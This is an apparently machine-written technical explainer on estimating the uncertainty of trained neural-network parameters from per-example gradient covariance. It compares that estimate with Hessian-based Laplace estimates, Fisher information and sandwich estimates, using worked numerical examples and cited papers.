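# Estimating the uncertainty of trained neural network parameters from gradient covariance

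## What does it mean for a fitted parameter to be uncertain?

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts them to make the function's outputs match a set of examples, and it ends at one setting. Many nearby settings would have matched the examples almost as well, and training on different examples from the same source would have produced a different setting. Parameter uncertainty estimation measures how much the parameters could have varied in these ways and expresses it as error bars on the parameters and the network's predictions.

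The idea is about as old as the practical use of neural networks. In *Transforming Neural-Net Output Levels to Probability Distributions*, Denker and LeCun studied the range of outputs consistent with an input and the training data. Soon afterwards, in *Bayesian Model Comparison and Backprop Nets*, David MacKay estimated error bars for parameters and outputs from the shape of the loss around the fitted value. Current methods estimate the spread of the parameters from the covariance of the per-example gradients, from the curvature of the loss (the Laplace estimate), or from both together (the sandwich estimate). Researchers check these estimates on small problems against Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a slow but more accurate sampling method.

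### Training as inference

Let θ stand for the list of P parameters, N for the number of training examples, and ℓᵢ(θ) for the loss on example i, a number that is small when the network does well on that example. Training minimises the average

L(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ ℓᵢ(θ).

Most losses in common use are negative log-likelihoods, meaning that ℓᵢ is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network with parameters θ assigns to the observed label. For a classifier, this is the cross-entropy loss. For regression, if labels scatter around the network's output f with Gaussian noise of variance σ², the loss is the squared error (y − f)² divided by 2σ², plus a constant. The factor 1/2σ² doesn't change where the minimum lies, so people who only want a fit usually drop it. Error bars require it, however, because it sets the scale of the loss.

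Weight decay, the habit of penalising large parameters during training, also has a probabilistic reading. Bayes' rule makes the posterior, the distribution of the parameters given the data, proportional to the likelihood times a prior. Take as prior a Gaussian centred on zero with inverse variance δ (the prior precision) for each parameter, and the rule becomes

−log p(θ | data) = N·L(θ) + (δ/2)·‖θ‖² + constant.

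Minimising the right-hand side is training with weight decay, so the fitted value θ̂ is the peak of the posterior. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier, 2026) observes that the loss surface of a regularised network contains the whole posterior, and that ordinary training keeps only the peak.

### Why curvature measures certainty

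For a single parameter, ignoring the prior, the posterior is proportional to exp(−N·L(θ)). The slope of the loss is zero at its minimum θ̂, so near θ̂ the loss is approximately a parabola, L(θ) ≈ L(θ̂) + ½h(θ − θ̂)², where h is the second derivative at θ̂. Substituting this into the posterior gives exp(−N·h·(θ − θ̂)²/2), up to a constant factor, which is a Gaussian with variance 1/(N·h). The posterior is narrow when the loss curves sharply, because a small move away from θ̂ makes the data much less probable, and wide when the loss is nearly flat, because many values remain plausible.

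Suppose we estimate an average θ from measurements xᵢ whose noise has standard deviation σ = 2. The loss on each measurement is (xᵢ − θ)²/8, and its second derivative with respect to θ is h = 1/4. With 100 measurements, the variance of θ is 1/(100h) = 4/100, so its standard deviation is 0.2, which matches the usual standard error σ/√N. With 10,000 measurements, h is still 1/4 and the standard deviation falls to 0.02.

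The curvature does not grow with the size N of the dataset because L is an average over examples. The variance therefore depends on N only through an explicit factor 1/N. *General Uncertainty Estimation with Delta Variances* (Schmitt, Shawe-Taylor and van Hasselt, 2025) uses the same convention. MacKay instead summed over examples, so his inverse curvature is the variance with no further factor. Mixing up the two conventions makes the variance wrong by a factor of N.

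### Posterior spread and sampling spread

The 0.2 in the example has two meanings. The first is the posterior spread, which treats the 100 measurements as fixed and θ as uncertain. Given these data, the plausible values of θ have a standard deviation of 0.2. The second is the sampling spread, which is how much the fitted value would vary if someone repeatedly collected 100 fresh measurements and refitted θ while the true average stayed fixed. Those fitted values would also have a standard deviation of 0.2.

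The spread of the posterior gives a credible interval, which contains the parameter with a stated probability given the observed data. A confidence interval is based on how much the estimate would vary across repeated datasets, and the procedure for constructing it captures the true value in a stated fraction of them. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026) write in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* that particle physicists have historically reported confidence intervals, while astrophysicists and cosmologists more often work with posteriors. Machine learning research regularly uses both approaches. Schmitt and colleagues define the uncertainty of a prediction through the posterior, then present resampling the data as the frequentist counterpart. Nodet and George (2026), in *Tracing sources of epistemic uncertainty in deep learning predictions*, start by asking what would have happened with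 a different training set.

This is often harmless because of the Bernstein–von Mises theorem. Under regularity conditions, and if the model is correct, the posterior approaches a Gaussian centred on the maximum-likelihood fit as the number of data points N grows. The Gaussian's covariance is the inverse Fisher information divided by N, which is also the sampling covariance of the fit. The Fisher information is the expected outer product of the loss gradients when labels come from the model, and for a correct model it equals the expected curvature of the loss. Haußmann and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a biased coin that lands on one side 35% of the time. After one toss the posterior still looks like the prior, and after 10,000 tosses it coincides with the Gaussian.

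This agreement breaks down when the model is misspecified, meaning that no parameter value makes it match the true distribution. Suppose the analyst of the 100 measurements assumes the noise has standard deviation 1 when it is really 2. The assumed curvature is then 1 and the posterior standard deviation is 0.1, but the fitted average would scatter by 0.2 over repeated datasets. With 10,000 measurements, the posterior standard deviation is 0.01 and the scatter is 0.02, so the ratio is still two. In *Robust Standard Errors for Bayesian Posterior Functionals via the Infinitesimal Jackknife*, Luo and Ji (2026) state more generally that the gap between the posterior and sampling covariances does not close as the sample grows. In their simulations, the posterior standard deviation was well below the true standard error when the errors were heavy-tailed and their size depended on the predictors,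 but the two agreed when the model was correct. *Variational bagging* (2025) explains that the posterior's limiting covariance under misspecification is still the inverse curvature.

The choice between posterior spread and sampling spread matters most when the model is wrong, and a neural network with an assumed noise distribution is presumably always somewhat wrong. A user who accepts the model and must act on one dataset wants the posterior spread, while one who wants to know whether the result would replicate wants the sampling spread. The second user must also choose between two kinds of redrawing, which Nodet and George distinguish: redrawing only the labels, at the same inputs, or redrawing the inputs as well. In linear regression without regularisation, the two give similar answers if the model is correct. But if a straight line is fitted to a curve, the slope depends on which inputs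 were sampled, even when the labels have no noise.

Retraining on the same data with a different random start can also change the result. Haußmann and colleagues count this separately, as training variability. A spread computed around a single fitted value does not include it.

### Many parameters at once

With P parameters, the slope becomes the gradient, a vector of P first derivatives, and the curvature becomes the Hessian H, the P × P matrix of second derivatives of L. The variance becomes a covariance matrix Σ. Its diagonal entries are the variances of the individual parameters, and its off-diagonal entries are covariances, which measure how far two parameters vary together. The variance 1/(N·h) becomes Σ = H⁻¹/N. A Gaussian prior adds its precision δ to the curvature, giving Σ = (N·H + δI)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix. As N grows, the data term N·H grows and δ stays the same.

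An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix only stretches or shrinks, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. At a minimum of the loss, each eigenvalue λ of H is the curvature of the loss along its eigenvector, and the parameters have standard deviation 1/√(N·λ) in that direction. Large networks have many eigenvalues close to zero, which correspond to combinations of parameters that the data barely constrain.

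*Toy examples and pitfalls of the Fisher information matrix* (Adrian Price-Whelan, 2024) fits a straight line to eight points between x = 0 and x = 10 with known noise. The curvature matrix for the slope and intercept is summed over the points, so it equals N·H. It has 10,823 and 157 on the diagonal and 1,227 off it. Its inverse gives standard deviations of 0.028 for the slope and 0.234 for the intercept, exactly what the least-squares formulas give. The off-diagonal entry of the inverse is −0.0062, which corresponds to a correlation of −0.94, so a steeper line fits nearly as well if it also has a lower intercept.

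The eigenvalues of N·H are about 10,960 along the stiff direction and 18 along the loose one, which give standard deviations of roughly 0.01 and 0.24. Moving along the loose direction lowers the slope by 0.11 for every increase of 1 in the intercept. This pivots the line about a point inside the range of the data, so the loss increases little.

### From parameters to predictions

Few users care about the slope or the intercept as such, let alone about the millionth weight of a network. They want an error bar on an output, and the delta method supplies one. Let φ be the gradient of the prediction f(x; θ) with respect to the parameters, evaluated at θ̂. To first order f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ̂) + φᵀ(θ − θ̂). The only random part is φᵀθ, and therefore

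Var f(x; θ) ≈ φᵀ Σ φ.

*Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Learning Classification by the Delta Method* (2019) describes epistemic uncertainty as a combination of parameter sensitivity, meaning how much the output changes when the parameters change, and parameter uncertainty, meaning how much the parameters might vary.

For Price-Whelan's line, the gradient φ is (x, 1). At x = 8, among the data, the standard deviation of the prediction is 0.08. Dropping the off-diagonal terms of Σ would give 0.32, four times too wide, because those terms account for how errors in slope and intercept cancel there. At x = 20, far outside the data, the full formula gives 0.35.

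The line is linear in its parameters, so the formula is exact. Schmitt and colleagues use a nonlinear example, in which a model learns the chance θ of surviving one year and the user wants the ten-year chance θ¹⁰. Say 90 of 100 patients survived the year. Then θ̂ = 0.9, the curvature of the average loss is 1/(0.9 × 0.1) ≈ 11.1, and the variance of θ is 1/(100 × 11.1) = 0.0009, a standard deviation of 0.03. The derivative of θ¹⁰ at 0.9 is 10 × 0.9⁹ ≈ 3.87, so the ten-year estimate is 0.35 with a standard deviation of 3.87 × 0.03 ≈ 0.12. Moving θ up and down by 0.03 and recomputing gives 0.48 and 0.25, so the true range is lopsided, while the delta method gives a symmetric one. In their simulations of this problem, the median of the method's variance estimates was close to the actual variance. Results were reasonable once N passed about ten, though the method did worse for θ¹⁰ than for θ.

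The approximation requires the parameters to be roughly Gaussian and close enough to θ̂ that the model is nearly linear in them, as *On the validity of using the delta method* (2023) explains. It also requires Σ, which has P² entries, or a trillion for a network with a million parameters.

### Limited data and irreducible noise

The delta method gives the uncertainty of the network's output, not of the next observation, which also includes noise. In the measurement example, the average is known to within 0.2, but a new measurement will still differ from it by about 2. The variances add, giving 4 + 0.04 = 4.04 with 100 measurements and 4.0004 with 10,000. The smaller term is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from having limited data. The larger term is aleatoric uncertainty, which is noise that more data of the same kind will not remove. Noisier labels increase both terms, because they also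 leave the parameters less certain (the 0.04 is σ²/N).

A network trained in the usual way can estimate only the noise. Hauberg, in *Bayesian deep learning*, a 2026 lecture at the Technical University of Denmark, points out that the noise level estimated by a maximum-likelihood fit does not measure the accuracy of the prediction, and that adding weight decay does not change this. The covariance of the parameters is needed to estimate that accuracy.

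The border between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on the model. For example, *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) notes that someone who knew a coin's full physical state could predict a toss better than chance, though the toss looks aleatoric without that knowledge. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) calls the split a modelling convention. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) argues that what counts as reducible depends on which data one can collect, because some ignorance survives any amount of data from the source at hand but can be resolved by a single sample from another source.

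This matters for active learning, where a system selects examples with high epistemic uncertainty for people to label next. Labelling more examples helps little if the uncertainty comes from noise. Nodet and George therefore compute two error bars for each prediction, one that grows mainly where training data is sparse and one that also grows where labels are noisy. On California house prices, the two error bars flag different districts. Districts flagged by the first need more data, and those flagged by the second need better features or cleaner labels.

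Error bars also help detect unfamiliar inputs, as the growth from 0.08 to 0.35 along the straight line suggests, and a system can pass such cases to a person. For language models, the evidence so far is mixed. Grünefeld and colleagues replaced Σ with a multiple of the identity, which reduces the delta method to the squared length of φ, and used this quantity to predict which answers were correct. Combined with a noise estimate, it scored 0.63, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. On TriviaQA, which tests factual recall, it did little better than chance.

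## How does the covariance of per-example gradients give the uncertainty of the parameters?

The straight-line example took its error bars from the Hessian H, a matrix of second derivatives that ordinary training never computes. The gradient-covariance estimate needs only first derivatives, which training computes at every step. Let gᵢ be the per-example gradient, meaning the P derivatives of the loss on example i, taken at the fitted value θ̂. The gradient covariance

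G = (1/N) Σᵢ gᵢgᵢᵀ

is a P × P matrix whose entry in row j and column k is the average over the examples of derivative j times derivative k. The estimate of the parameter covariance is G⁻¹/N.

Parameters with larger per-example gradients have smaller uncertainty. At the minimum of a loss without weight decay, the gᵢ add up to zero, but they are not each zero, because a higher value of a parameter would fit some examples better and a lower value would fit others better. A parameter's derivatives are large when a small change to it makes some labels much more probable and others much less, so the data constrain it tightly. If changing the parameter hardly alters the loss on any example, all its derivatives are small and the data barely constrain it.

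### The information identity

For a correct model, the expected outer product of the gradients equals the expected Hessian, and the proof uses only the fact that probabilities add up to one.

For a fixed input, let p(y) be the probability that the network with parameters θ assigns to label y. The loss is ℓ = −log p(y), and its gradient is g = −∇p/p. The probabilities sum to 1 for every θ, so Σ ∇p = 0. Substituting ∇p = −p·g gives Σ p·g = 0, which means the expected gradient is zero when the labels come from the model itself.

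Differentiating g once more gives

∇²ℓ = ggᵀ − ∇²p/p.

The expected value of the last term is Σ p·(∇²p/p) = Σ ∇²p, which is the second derivative of a sum that always equals one, and hence zero. What remains is

E[∇²ℓ] = E[ggᵀ].

For continuous labels, the sums become integrals, and the proof needs the derivative of the integral to equal the integral of the derivative. This can fail if the range of possible labels depends on θ, as it does for a uniform distribution between 0 and θ.

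The two sides are equal, and their average over inputs is the Fisher information F. In the earlier example of 100 measurements with noise of standard deviation 2, the gradient of one measurement's loss is (θ − xᵢ)/4. Its expected square is 4/16 = 1/4, which equals the curvature h.

The expectations in the identity are taken over labels drawn from the model, while G uses the labels in the dataset. In *Fishers for Free?*, Li, Dangel and colleagues (2025) write the Fisher information in terms of "would-be" gradients, computed with labels sampled from the network's own predictions. If the model is correct and θ̂ is close to the true parameters, the observed labels come from nearly the same distribution as labels sampled from the model. G and H are then both averages of N terms with nearly the same expected value F, and both approach F as N grows. If the model is misspecified, G and H generally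 approach different matrices.

### The Bernstein–von Mises theorem

Because of the identity, G can be used in place of the curvature, which the Bernstein–von Mises theorem connects to the posterior. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Bernstein-von Mises theorem* traces the theorem's history from Laplace through Bernstein and von Mises to Lucien Le Cam's work on maximum likelihood.

The argument, in outline, looks at the posterior through a magnifying glass. Let θ₀ be the true parameters and write θ = θ₀ + h/√N, so that h measures deviations in units that shrink as the data grow. Expanding the log-likelihood around θ₀ gives, up to a constant,

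hᵀΔ − ½ hᵀFh + remainder,

where Δ is minus the sum of the gradients at θ₀, divided by √N. The remainder is a sum of N terms of size about (1/√N)³, so it shrinks like 1/√N. The prior is nearly constant over a region of width 1/√N, so it drops out when we normalise the posterior. The exponential of the quadratic that is left is a Gaussian with covariance F⁻¹ in h, which is F⁻¹/N in θ. Its centre is, to leading order, the maximum-likelihood fit.

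Making this rigorous takes several conditions. van der Vaart (2012), in *Bayes Procedures*, a chapter of the textbook *Asymptotic Statistics*, proves that posteriors in smooth parametric models become Gaussian. *Bernstein-von Mises Theorem* (2025), a set of notes on the proof, lists what it requires:

- The examples are independent draws from the model at θ₀, and θ₀ lies in the interior of the parameter space.
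- The model is differentiable in quadratic mean, which means that the square root of the probability density has a derivative in θ on average over the data. Isolated kinks in the loss do no harm.
- The Fisher information has an inverse.
- Different parameter values give different distributions.
- Some sequence of statistical tests can tell θ₀ from every value outside a bounded neighbourhood, with error rates that fall to zero as N grows.
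- The prior density is bounded, and it is continuous and positive near θ₀. *The Semiparametric Bernstein–von Mises Theorem* calls a prior "thick" at θ₀ if its density is continuous and strictly positive there.

Under these conditions, the total variation distance between the posterior and the Gaussian goes to zero in probability. This distance is the largest difference between the two distributions' probabilities for the same set of parameter values, so the theorem covers intervals and tail probabilities as well as variances. Replacing the unknown F with G gives the gradient-covariance estimate of the posterior spread, G⁻¹/N. If the model is correct, the same matrix also estimates the sampling spread.

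Schmitt and colleagues use G⁻¹/N as their standard choice for this reason. They give the error of the resulting prediction variance as order N^(−1.5). The variance itself is of order 1/N, so the relative error shrinks like 1/√N. They also call the theorem's conditions strong, and a neural network violates several of them. Swapping two hidden units, along with their connections, changes the parameters but not the function, so different parameter values can give the same distribution. A hidden unit that never activates makes the Fisher information singular. The theorem also assumes that P stays fixed while N grows, whereas many networks have more parameters than examples, which makes G singular. For a network, the theorem is best read as a local argument about one minimum and the directions that the data constrain.

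The theorem also doesn't give the N at which the Gaussian becomes accurate. For example, Price-Whelan fits the frequency of a sine wave to three noisy observations. Many separate frequencies fit them well, and the curvature at any one peak contains no information about the others.

### The procedure

The basic algorithm has five steps.

1. Train until the gradient of the full objective, including weight decay, is close to zero.
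2. For each example, compute the gradient of −log p for its observed label, leaving out the weight-decay term.
3. Average the outer products of these N vectors to get G. If J is the N × P matrix with the gᵢ as its rows, G = JᵀJ/N.
4. Add the prior: G + (δ/N)·I, where δ is the prior precision.
5. Invert the result and divide by N.

The output is Σ = (N·G + δI)⁻¹, which is the earlier formula (N·H + δI)⁻¹ with G in place of H.

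How long the first step takes depends on the network. For a digit classifier with 93,322 parameters, *Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Learning Classification by the Delta Method* reports 90,000 training iterations, with the learning rate falling in stages from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁶. At the end of training, the gradient of the objective had length 0.016.

The second step requires the loss to be a true negative log-likelihood, and a wrongly scaled loss distorts G more than H. If we drop the factor 1/8 from the loss in the measurement example, leaving (xᵢ − θ)², the curvature grows eightfold, from 1/4 to 2, but the squared gradients grow 64-fold, from 1/4 to 16. With 100 measurements, the Laplace estimate of the standard deviation falls from 0.2 to 0.07, and the gradient-covariance estimate falls from 0.2 to 0.025. For a regression network, we therefore need to estimate the noise variance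 before computing G.

The Hessian of the regularised loss already includes the prior term in the fourth step, but outer products of data gradients do not, so we have to add it by hand. Training code usually minimises the average loss plus (λ/2)·‖θ‖², in which case λ = δ/N and the term to add is λI. The appendix of the same delta-method paper treats the average loss as though it were the full negative log-posterior, and states a prior precision of λ/2. The value consistent with the paper's own estimator is N·λ. With 60,000 training images and λ = 0.01, the prior precision is 600 rather than 0.005, so the prior gives each weight a standard deviation of about 0.04.

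Because G is an average, a random subset of the examples can estimate it, but the last step must still divide by the full N. Unlike the Hessian of a network, G cannot have negative eigenvalues, since vᵀGv is an average of squares for any vector v. Khan, Nielsen and colleagues (2018), in *Fast and Scalable Bayesian Deep Learning by Weight-Perturbation in Adam*, replaced second derivatives with squared gradients partly because negative curvature would have given a negative variance.

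### A coin tossed 100 times

Suppose a coin lands heads 70 times in 100 tosses. A classifier with one parameter θ, the logit, predicts heads with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). Fitting it to the tosses gives p̂ = 0.7, so θ̂ = log(0.7/0.3) = 0.847.

The gradient of the loss is p − 1 for a head and p for a tail. At the fit, the 70 heads each have gradient −0.3 and the 30 tails each have gradient 0.7. The sum is −21 + 21 = 0. The average square is

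G = 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.063 + 0.147 = 0.21.

The second derivative of the loss is p(1 − p) for both heads and tails, so H = 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. G and H are equal here because a model with one free probability fits the observed frequencies exactly. Without a prior, the variance of θ is 1/(100 × 0.21) = 0.048 and the standard deviation is 0.218.

With a uniform prior on p, the exact posterior is a Beta distribution with parameters 71 and 31, which gives the logit of p a mean of 0.838 and a standard deviation of 0.217. The approximation's standard deviation is therefore off by less than 1%, and its centre is about 0.01 too high. Converted back to probabilities, the approximate 95% interval is 0.603 to 0.782, and the exact one is 0.604 to 0.781. The approximate standard deviation is also close to the sampling spread. If the true chance of heads is 0.7, the fitted logit has a standard deviation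 of about 0.22 over repeated sets of 100 tosses.

With 7 heads in 10 tosses, G is still 0.21, which gives a standard deviation of 0.69. The exact posterior standard deviation is 0.65, so the estimate is 7% too wide. The method fails with ten heads in ten tosses, because the loss keeps falling as θ grows and there is no finite fit. The gradients shrink towards zero, so without a prior the estimated variance grows without limit, although the exact posterior under the uniform prior has a standard deviation of 1.32.

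### Per-example gradients and minibatches

Training processes examples in minibatches, and standard software returns only the sum or average of the gradients in each batch. Squaring that average is not the same as averaging the squared per-example gradients. *Dissecting Adam* (2017) gives the variance of a minibatch gradient as the per-example variance divided by the batch size M. If the mean gradient is zero, the average outer product of minibatch gradients is therefore about G/M. Inverting it gives a covariance M times too large and standard deviations √M times too wide, which is ten times too wide for batches of 100.

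Khan and colleagues derive the exact result for a single parameter. When M examples are drawn without replacement from N, the expected square of the minibatch gradient is

w·(average squared gradient) + (1 − w)·(full gradient)², with w = (N − M)/(M(N − 1)).

For M = 1, w is 1 and the result is the diagonal entry of G. For M = N, w is 0 and only the square of the full gradient remains, which is zero at an unregularised minimum. If we compute the coin's gradients in random batches of ten, w = 90/990 = 1/11, so the average square falls from 0.21 to 0.019 and the estimated standard deviation of θ rises from 0.22 to 0.72.

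Multiplying by 1/w, or roughly by M, restores the scale when the full gradient is negligible. The estimate is still worse, because N/M batches supply at most N/M independent directions in parameter space, whereas N examples could supply up to N. The outer product of a batch's summed gradient also contains a cross term gᵢgⱼᵀ for every pair of different examples. Li and colleagues point out that a rescaled minibatch estimate is unbiased if the labels come from the model, but biased with the observed labels. When the labels come from the model, each gradient has expected value zero, so the cross terms cancel on average. The observed labels are fixed, so the cross terms need not cancel.

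Khan and colleagues measured the effect while fitting a Gaussian to the posterior during training. On logistic regression with a breast-cancer dataset of 683 examples, they compared the fitted Gaussian with the best Gaussian with independent parameters. The method that squared minibatch gradients came closer to this optimum as the batch shrank, and at a batch size of one it nearly matched the method that squared per-example gradients. In a small network with 64 hidden units, the minibatch method also got worse as the batch grew from 1 to 128.

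The minibatch version is convenient because the widely used Adam optimiser already stores a running average of squared minibatch gradients. Li and colleagues used this stored average in place of the per-example squares in six settings, including merging several trained models into one, and found similar performance. Many of these uses depend only on the relative sizes of the entries, so a common factor of M doesn't affect them, but it does affect error bars, which depend on the absolute size. The stored average also includes gradients computed at earlier parameter values, before training had converged.

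Computing the gradients one example at a time avoids these problems but loses the speed of parallel processing. Specialised software can recover much of that speed.

### Centring

A covariance matrix normally measures variation around the mean, but G does not subtract the mean gradient ḡ. The centred matrix is C = G − ḡḡᵀ. At the minimum of a loss without weight decay, ḡ is zero, so C = G.

With weight decay, the fitted value minimises the data loss plus the penalty, so the two gradients balance and the data gradient on its own is not zero. Setting the total to zero gives ḡ = −(δ/N)·θ̂, and hence

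G − C = (δ/N)²·θ̂θ̂ᵀ.

This matrix has rank one, so it acts only along the direction θ̂. In the coin example, a Gaussian prior with precision 1 on the logit pulls the fit from 0.847 to 0.809. The mean gradient becomes −0.0081, so G is 0.21007 and C is 0.21000, and the choice between them hardly matters here.

Adding ḡḡᵀ can matter more in a heavily regularised network. It lowers the variance in any direction by a factor of at most 1 + λ‖θ̂‖², with λ = δ/N as before. *Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Learning Classification by the Delta Method* reports a final training objective of 0.257 for its digit classifier. This includes the penalty (λ/2)·‖θ̂‖², so λ‖θ̂‖² is at most twice that, or 0.514. At an exact minimum, the uncentred matrix would therefore lower the variance in any direction by at most about a third, and the standard deviation by at most a fifth.

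Neither G nor C is exact for the posterior spread, because the identity holds for gradients whose expected value is zero. C is the natural choice for the sampling spread, because the fitted value changes between datasets as the average gradient varies around its mean. Computing ḡ first is useful in either case, because if it differs much from −(δ/N)·θ̂, training has not converged, and G contains a spurious term that makes the parameters look more certain than they are.

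### From econometrics to machine learning

The estimator entered econometrics as a way to save computation. In *Estimation and Inference in Nonlinear Structural Models*, Berndt, Hall and colleagues (1974) wanted to fit systems of nonlinear equations by maximum likelihood, such as models of how demand for many goods depends on prices and income. Their likelihood already contained first derivatives of the model, so its Hessian required third derivatives, which they called "both unnecessary and dangerous". There were so many of these derivatives that Newton's method was practical only for small models.

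Berndt and colleagues replaced the Hessian with the sample covariance of the gradients across observations. At each iteration, their algorithm multiplies the inverse of this matrix by the total gradient to choose a direction, then searches along it for a step that improves the likelihood sufficiently. Because the matrix is positive definite, the direction always points uphill, whereas Newton's method can point downhill when the likelihood is not concave. They showed that the matrix converges to the Hessian as the number of observations grows. Its inverse, divided by the number of observations, is a consistent estimate of the parameter covariance, so the last iteration provides the error bars with no extra computation.

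They credited the underlying statistical relation to a textbook by Kendall and Stuart and claimed only its use in numerical maximisation as new. They state in their abstract that the covariance of the estimator equals the covariance of the gradient, but it should equal the inverse of the gradient's covariance, which is what their algorithm computes.

Econometricians now often call the algorithm BHHH, after its authors' initials, and the covariance estimate the outer-product-of-gradients (OPG) estimator. In machine learning, G is usually called the empirical Fisher matrix, but Li and colleagues, like many of its users, call its diagonal simply the Fisher for most of their paper. Khan and colleagues call the squared per-example gradients a Gauss–Newton approximation, a name that more often refers to a matrix built from the derivatives of the network's outputs. To know what "Fisher" means in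 a paper or software library, a reader has to check whether the gradients use the observed labels or labels drawn from the model.

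## When does the gradient covariance differ from the curvature of the loss?

By the information identity, the gradient covariance G and the curvature H agree when the observed labels scatter around the network's predictions as much as the model implies. If the labels scatter more or less than that, G and H differ and give different error bars for the same network.

### Four matrices

Two further matrices help to explain the gap. The parameters determine the network's output f, and f and the label together determine the loss. As before, let φ be the gradient of f with respect to the parameters. For a network with one output, the chain rule splits the second derivative of one example's loss into two parts:

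∇²ℓ = ℓ″·φφᵀ + ℓ′·∇²f,

where ℓ′ and ℓ″ are the first and second derivatives of the loss with respect to f. The first part comes from the curvature of the loss function and the second from the curvature of the network. The generalised Gauss–Newton matrix averages only the first part over the examples. It has no negative eigenvalues if the loss is convex in f, as squared error and cross-entropy are.

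The fourth matrix is the Fisher information F, which uses labels drawn from the model. The table gives each example's contribution to the average, first for a regression with assumed noise variance σ² and residual r = f − y, then for a yes/no classifier with logit f, predicted probability p and label y equal to 0 or 1.

| Matrix | Labels | Regression | Yes/no classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian H | observed | φφᵀ/σ² + (r/σ²)·∇²f | p(1 − p)·φφᵀ + (p − y)·∇²f |
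| Gauss–Newton | none needed | φφᵀ/σ² | p(1 − p)·φφᵀ |
| Fisher F | drawn from the model | φφᵀ/σ² | p(1 − p)·φφᵀ |
| Gradient covariance G | observed | (r²/σ⁴)·φφᵀ | (p − y)²·φφᵀ |

The Fisher and Gauss–Newton matrices are equal at every parameter value for both losses, because a label drawn from the model has an expected squared residual of σ² for regression and p(1 − p) for the classifier. *Low Rank Based Subspace Inference for the Laplace Approximation* (2025) gives the general condition that the second derivative of the loss with respect to the outputs must not depend on the label. A regression network that predicts both the mean and the noise variance violates this condition.

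The Gauss–Newton matrix equals the Hessian if f is linear in the parameters, as in linear or logistic regression, or if ℓ′ is zero on every example. Otherwise, they differ by at most the average size of ℓ′ times a bound on the curvature of f, so the gap shrinks as the fit improves.

The gradient covariance G and the Fisher information matrix F agree if the squared residuals match their expected value under the model. Suppose the label y is 1 with true probability q, and the model predicts probability p. The expected value of (p − y)² is then q(1 − q) + (p − q)², which equals p(1 − p) only if p = q or p = 1/2. The second case is a coincidence, and it makes G equal F in a logistic regression whose parameters are all still zero.

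**Gradient covariance and Hessian.** By the information identity, these agree for a correct model with enough data, but generally not otherwise.

### Residuals and curvature

Suppose we fit a regression with one parameter θ and prediction θx to N = 100 examples whose mean squared input is 1, without weight decay. We assume a noise variance of 1, but the residuals have variance 0.25 at every input. Here φ = x, so H = 1 and the Laplace variance is 1/(100 × 1) = 0.01, a standard deviation of 0.1. The gradient of one example's loss is rx, so G = 0.25 and the variance estimated from the gradient covariance is 1/(100 × 0.25) = 0.04, a standard deviation of 0.2.

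The Laplace value is exactly the posterior variance under the assumed model with a flat prior. The sandwich estimate approximates the variance of the fitted θ over repeated datasets, which is 0.25/100 = 0.0025. The value of 0.04 is therefore four times too large as a posterior variance and 16 times too large as a sampling variance.

More generally, if the residual variance is ρ times the assumed variance of 1, the posterior variance is 1/N, the sampling variance is ρ/N and the gradient-covariance estimate is 1/(ρN). The estimate moves in the wrong direction because noisier data produce larger gradients, which narrow the error bars. If we correct the assumed noise variance to 0.25, H and G both become 4, and all three variances equal 0.0025.

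*Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (Kunstner, Balles and Hennig, 2019) generalised this point into a critique of using G as a measure of curvature. The regression column of the table gives its formulas for least squares with σ² = 1. G weights each example by its squared residual, unlike the Gauss–Newton matrix. A badly fitted example therefore counts heavily in G, although it constrains the parameters no more than a well-fitted example with the same input.

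They examine two arguments in favour of G. One is that G is a Gauss–Newton matrix. This is formally true if we split the loss differently, with the probability b of the observed label as the inner function and −log b as the outer one. However, the Gauss–Newton matrix drops a term proportional to the slope of the outer function, so it approximates the curvature accurately only when that slope is small. The slope of −log b is −1/b, which for a classifier is at least 1 in size, even when the fit is perfect.

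The other argument is that G approaches F near a minimum if the model fits well. Kunstner and colleagues reply that this requires a correct model, and enough data relative to the model's capacity to recover the true parameters. Neither being near a minimum nor predicting accurately is sufficient. They fitted logistic regressions to three artificial datasets of 1,000 points. In the first, the two classes were Gaussian clouds of the same shape, so logistic regression was the correct model, and G matched F well at the minimum. In the other two, the clouds differed in width or orientation, and G matched F poorly even though the classifier was at least 85% accurate, compared with 73% on the first.

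They also fitted a straight line to y = x + x²/2 + noise, with x drawn from a standard normal distribution and noise variance 1. If the line has an intercept, the best fit has slope 1 and intercept 1/2, and its residuals are largest at extreme values of x, where the slope's gradient is also largest. The slope's entry in H is 1, but its entry in G is 3.5. With 1,000 points, the Laplace estimate of the slope's standard deviation is 0.032, the gradient-covariance estimate is 0.017, and the actual standard deviation over repeated datasets is 0.059.

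### Measurements on trained networks

These examples show that G can be wrong, but not how wrong it is for real networks. In *On the interplay between noise and curvature*, Thomas, Pedregosa and colleagues (2019) computed H, F and G exactly for five small architectures, from logistic regression to convolutional networks. They trained the models on three image datasets, shrinking the images to 7 × 7 grey pixels to keep the matrices manageable, and varied the learning rate, batch size and number of examples.

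Early in training, H was not aligned with F and G, but all three matrices soon reached a very high cosine similarity. H and F also had nearly equal traces, while G was larger than both. If G were exactly α times F, the gradient-covariance error bars would have the right relative sizes but would all be too narrow by a factor of √α.

A low training loss does not guarantee that G is close to F. Thomas and colleagues prove a bound on the gap that depends on the χ² divergence, which averages the squared difference between true and predicted probabilities, divided by the predicted probability. A single label that the network considers nearly impossible can make this divergence very large while barely changing the average loss.

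More recent work tests whether a single factor α is enough. *TPV* (2025) derives such a factor for the trace: near a minimum, the trace of the gradient covariance is approximately the residual variance times the trace of a curvature matrix, as in the regression example. The trace summarizes each matrix in one number, whereas Zhang, Yang and Tu (2026), in *On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature*, compared the matrices direction by direction, within single layers of about 2,500 weights.

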